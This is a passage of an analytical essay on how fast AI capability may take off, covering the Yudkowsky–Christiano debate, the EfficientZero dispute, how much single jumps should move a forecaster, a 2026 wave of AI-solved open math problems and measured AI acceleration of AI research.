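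Shah replied that nuclear weapons used entirely new physics, which gave people a specific reason to expect a jump, and that he knew of nothing comparable in AI. He also thought researchers had probably found many of AI's easy improvements over 60 years. A jump exactly around human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump somewhere along the way. He suggested that these considerations might lower the chance to about 5%, before allowing for the possibility that this way of reasoning is wrong.

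Christiano's main reply was that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as a success for his own view without saying where the next jump would come. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in machine learning. Cotra proposed choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would jump above their trends within two or three years.

Yudkowsky hesitated to bet because he expected that he and Christiano would set their odds using the same recent data, and that benchmarks would be especially smooth because developers aim for them. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system seems was harder to fool, but also harder to bet on. His hesitation is consistent with his belief that the future is mostly unpredictable, but forecasters who name no jumps in advance can't build a track record from the ones that occur. Christiano's view was also difficult to test. Whenever Yudkowsky tried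 to name an event that would count against it, he felt he was told that today's AI was too unlike the AI the theory was about.

Forecasts of a jump are informative when people write them down beforehand. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled some fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. By August, models might have been completing half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, but they were not. METR found that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress was roughly 50% faster, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

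### The EfficientZero dispute

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames of each game, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had trained MuZero on 200 million frames, 2,000 times as many. But MuZero seemed to have reached a higher level of play, so the improvement in efficiency was less than 2,000-fold, and nobody knew by how much.

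Shah pointed out that EfficientZero's mean and median scores were 2.7 and 2.8 times the previous best for the same amount of play. Yudkowsky objected to measuring the jump in scores and asked instead how many frames the earlier program would have needed to catch up. Gwern compared EfficientZero with a version of MuZero that learned repeatedly from stored play, and estimated that MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames. EfficientZero's first author told Yudkowsky that the team had not measured this systematically.

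Christiano then guessed that MuZero had been perhaps twice as efficient as the best method of the year before, which had been perhaps four times as efficient as its predecessor. After those gains, EfficientZero's fourfold gain was not a break in the trend. He also went through the 27 games separately and judged that EfficientZero had made significant, faster-than-usual progress in eight of them.

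Soon afterwards DeepMind published similar work, so a small team had not left it behind. DeepMind also turned out not to have cared much about learning from so little play. Christiano counted both facts, and the modest size of the gain, in his favour. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and wrote, "you win a Bayes point".

The point was small, because neither man had given odds before the result came out. Christiano said that even if DeepMind had worked hard on the problem and failed, he might have given a similar new project a 10–20% chance of making big progress, so a real jump would have counted only slightly against him. He also thought the area was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI.

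The small gain didn't refute Yudkowsky either. He said a tenfold improvement could lead to the kind of sudden progress he had in mind, but he thought it more likely that an innovation would turn some necessary step from impossible to expensive. In the story he was drafting, the crucial paper seems to offer only a 20% improvement. Atari scores can't show whether such innovations exist.

### How far one jump should move a reader

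A single jump can be weak evidence about takeoff, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose a small field like computer Go has a 30% chance of a ten-year jump within some period if the sudden view is right, and a 20% chance if the gradual view is right. A jump then favours the sudden view by 1.5 to one. Someone who was 30% confident in the sudden view should become 39% confident after a jump, and should drop only to 27% if there isn't one.

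A jump in a crowded and valuable field would be much stronger evidence. If such a jump has a 12% chance under the sudden view and a 3% chance under the gradual view, seeing one favours the sudden view by four to one and raises the same reader's confidence in it from 30% to 63%.

People also tend to hear about jumps but not about measures that stayed on trend. In AI Impacts' survey, the average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, someone watching 100 independent measures for ten years has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. AI has far more than 100 benchmarks, so somebody can nearly always point to one that has just jumped.

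The remedy is to settle the list of measures before counting. The next table assumes 20 small, independent fields with the same probabilities as before, 30% and 20%. The reader again starts 30% confident in the sudden view.

| Fields that jump, out of 20 | Confidence after counting only the jumps | Confidence after counting all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 8% |
| 5 | 76% | 31% |
| 8 | 92% | 69% |

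Five jumps is about as close to the six expected under the sudden view as to the four expected under the gradual view. A reader who sees the whole list therefore barely changes their mind, but one who hears only about the jumps becomes fairly sure of the sudden view.

People discussed AlphaGo, AlphaZero and GPT-3 because they were striking, which makes them a poor sample by this standard. A fair list would also include the programs that played other games, translated text or recognised speech in the same years. Real measures are also not independent, because one new method can improve results on several at once. Twenty of them therefore carry less information than the table implies.

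### The wave of solved problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI began to solve famous open math problems in large numbers. Mathematicians have worked on some of these problems for more than a century, so this is a better test of Christiano's account than Go was. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

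AI Impacts' formula gives a rough size for this jump. Mathematicians solved fewer than 32 of these problems in 34 years, so at that rate 32 solutions represent more than 34 years of progress. Subtracting the half-year they took leaves a lead of more than 33 years, well above the ten-year threshold. The ranking may exaggerate the lead, since papers keep mentioning problems that stay open. But the lead would fall below ten years only if mathematicians had solved these problems more than three times as fast as the count suggests.

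Unlike the Go ratings, this measure does not depend on how one converts between units. Go also had no comparable group of experts working for decades. But djbinder chose the measure after the wave had started, and one would expect a jump to show up most clearly in a list of solved problems, because mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve every problem on it. An AI that goes from slightly weaker than those mathematicians to slightly stronger may go from solving none of the problems to solving many. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic was a jump for the same reason, although aircraft had been improving steadily.

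AI's mathematical ability improved through visible stages. Models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry about an 80-year-old problem. As late as August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems as the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. Then on 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems.

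Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined that release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 major problems, and it got results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model wasn't just searching for exceptions. The average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated at $100 to $1,000. The jump therefore didn't come from using an extraordinary amount of computing per problem, though this doesn't count the computing used to train the model.

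One result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says where a certain function equals zero and so describes how the prime numbers are spread out. The important zeros all lie in a strip, and the hypothesis puts them on its centre line. Nobody had been able to rule out zeros in a band of fixed width at the edge of the strip. OpenAI's model ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side, with a computer-checked proof that took much more computing than the others. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

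Just over six weeks later, on 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis. A weaker version did come first, as Christiano's account predicts, but six weeks is very little warning. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, remarked that nobody had imagined proving the weaker result without getting the whole hypothesis too. The models used for the full proof were also not public, so the rest of the world could not have tested them beforehand.

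Whether this counts against Christiano again depends on where the boundary of the field is drawn. He had said that giant jumps surprise him when many people work on something and make slow, steady progress. Mathematics fits that description, and it jumped on this measure. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. So little money depended on solving these problems, which was Christiano's other condition, even though many mathematicians cared about them.

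Christiano said his view would be seriously challenged if a clever insight from a field without much competition led to a big application of AI. These results instead came from general models built by two of the best-funded laboratories in the world, so the AI industry produced a sudden change in a neighbouring field. Christiano's account may therefore be right about AI models and still give little comfort to people in other fields, where progress could change abruptly when those models become good enough.

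### AI that speeds up AI research

The mathematics results show how abruptly AI can affect another field, but takeoff depends more on how AI affects AI research. In 2021 Christiano suggested measuring how well AI can make further AI progress without human help, and said he expected this to improve continuously. OpenAI now publishes figures close to this measure. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day of human work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave newer figures in November.

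| Measure | Earlier figure | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks of two to four hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| AI use by the median researcher, per day at list prices | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |

The agents' success rate doubled in seven months, which means their odds of success nearly tripled. That is about 180 points on the Elo scale, an improvement but not an obvious jump. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate could understate the progress.

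Spending is rising much faster, but it measures OpenAI's research input rather than its output. OpenAI warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If AI did half the research work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. Experiments also need computing power, which adding more agents doesn't provide. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

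METR estimated the overall effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A combined score of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

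The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the central estimate is right, the speedup isn't a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. A year at 1.9 times the old rate puts progress only 0.9 years ahead of trend. If progress instead ran at two, four and eight times the old rate in three successive years, it would be four years ahead after the second year and would pass the ten-year threshold only in the third, ending 11 years ahead. A feedback loop could therefore be well under way before it produced a discontinuity by this measure, so a change in the rate of progress is a better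 early sign of such a loop than a jump.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might automate its own development, show how surprising METR's estimate was. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

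This is closer to a fair test than anything in the 2021 debate, because the forecasters had published their probabilities. They had also expected AI to speed up research, so they were unlikely to be biased against the result. But they compared their forecast with an estimate, not a direct measurement. Starting instead from the figure of 1.4 for all developers and attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives a speed-up of only about 1.3.

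All the forecasters behind the November update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simpler methods extend recent trends and mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of these methods assumes no further acceleration from automation and still gives a date by the end of 2027. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the median later.

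None of these methods needs a sudden new insight to produce an extremely fast takeoff; they build on trends that are already visible, much as Shulman had described. That agrees with Christiano's claims that AI that is mediocre at AI research would come before AI that is great at it, and that laboratories would pay a lot for the mediocre version. It doesn't show that he was right about how many years would separate the two, which Yudkowsky disputed with his reactor example.

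AlphaGo Zero's training levelled off within a fixed design, but AI research agents can also change the design. However, AI experiments give slower and less certain results than games of Go. If the ability to change the design outweighs this disadvantage, the speed-up should keep growing, but METR's estimate covers too short a period to tell whether it does.

### Whether takeoff has begun

Takeoff in Christiano's sense may not have started. His test concerns the growth of world output, which has not doubled in four years, let alone in one. One participant in a later online debate concluded that there had been little chance yet to test either side, because the argument was always about how fast AI would progress once it was far more advanced than it is now. On this view, AlphaGo and GPT-3 could at most test people's general forecasting habits.

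Another participant answered that takeoff had begun, but under conditions few had imagined. Models became better than most people at some things while staying worse at others, whereas people used to picture an AI reaching human level at everything at about the same time. These models are already speeding up programming and mathematics. If this account is right, there may never be a clear moment from which to measure the time between human-level and superhuman AI.

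The first participant thought this was a problem for the gradual view. If takeoff has begun, or if the short forecasts are right, it is happening while the economy looks fairly ordinary, which Christiano would have called a fast takeoff.

Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output started at the beginning of 2029. Under his test, the takeoff would count as slow only if output doubled between the start of 2025 and the end of 2028. If output grew at its usual rate in 2025 and 2026, it would need to grow by about 38% a year in 2027 and 2028. A later start would leave more time, so a slow takeoff is still possible if very powerful AI takes longer to arrive or to affect the economy.

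A takeoff that counts as fast by this test could still be continuous. Yudkowsky had predicted that little would show in output before the end, and Christiano had predicted that each system would have a slightly weaker predecessor. Both could be right.
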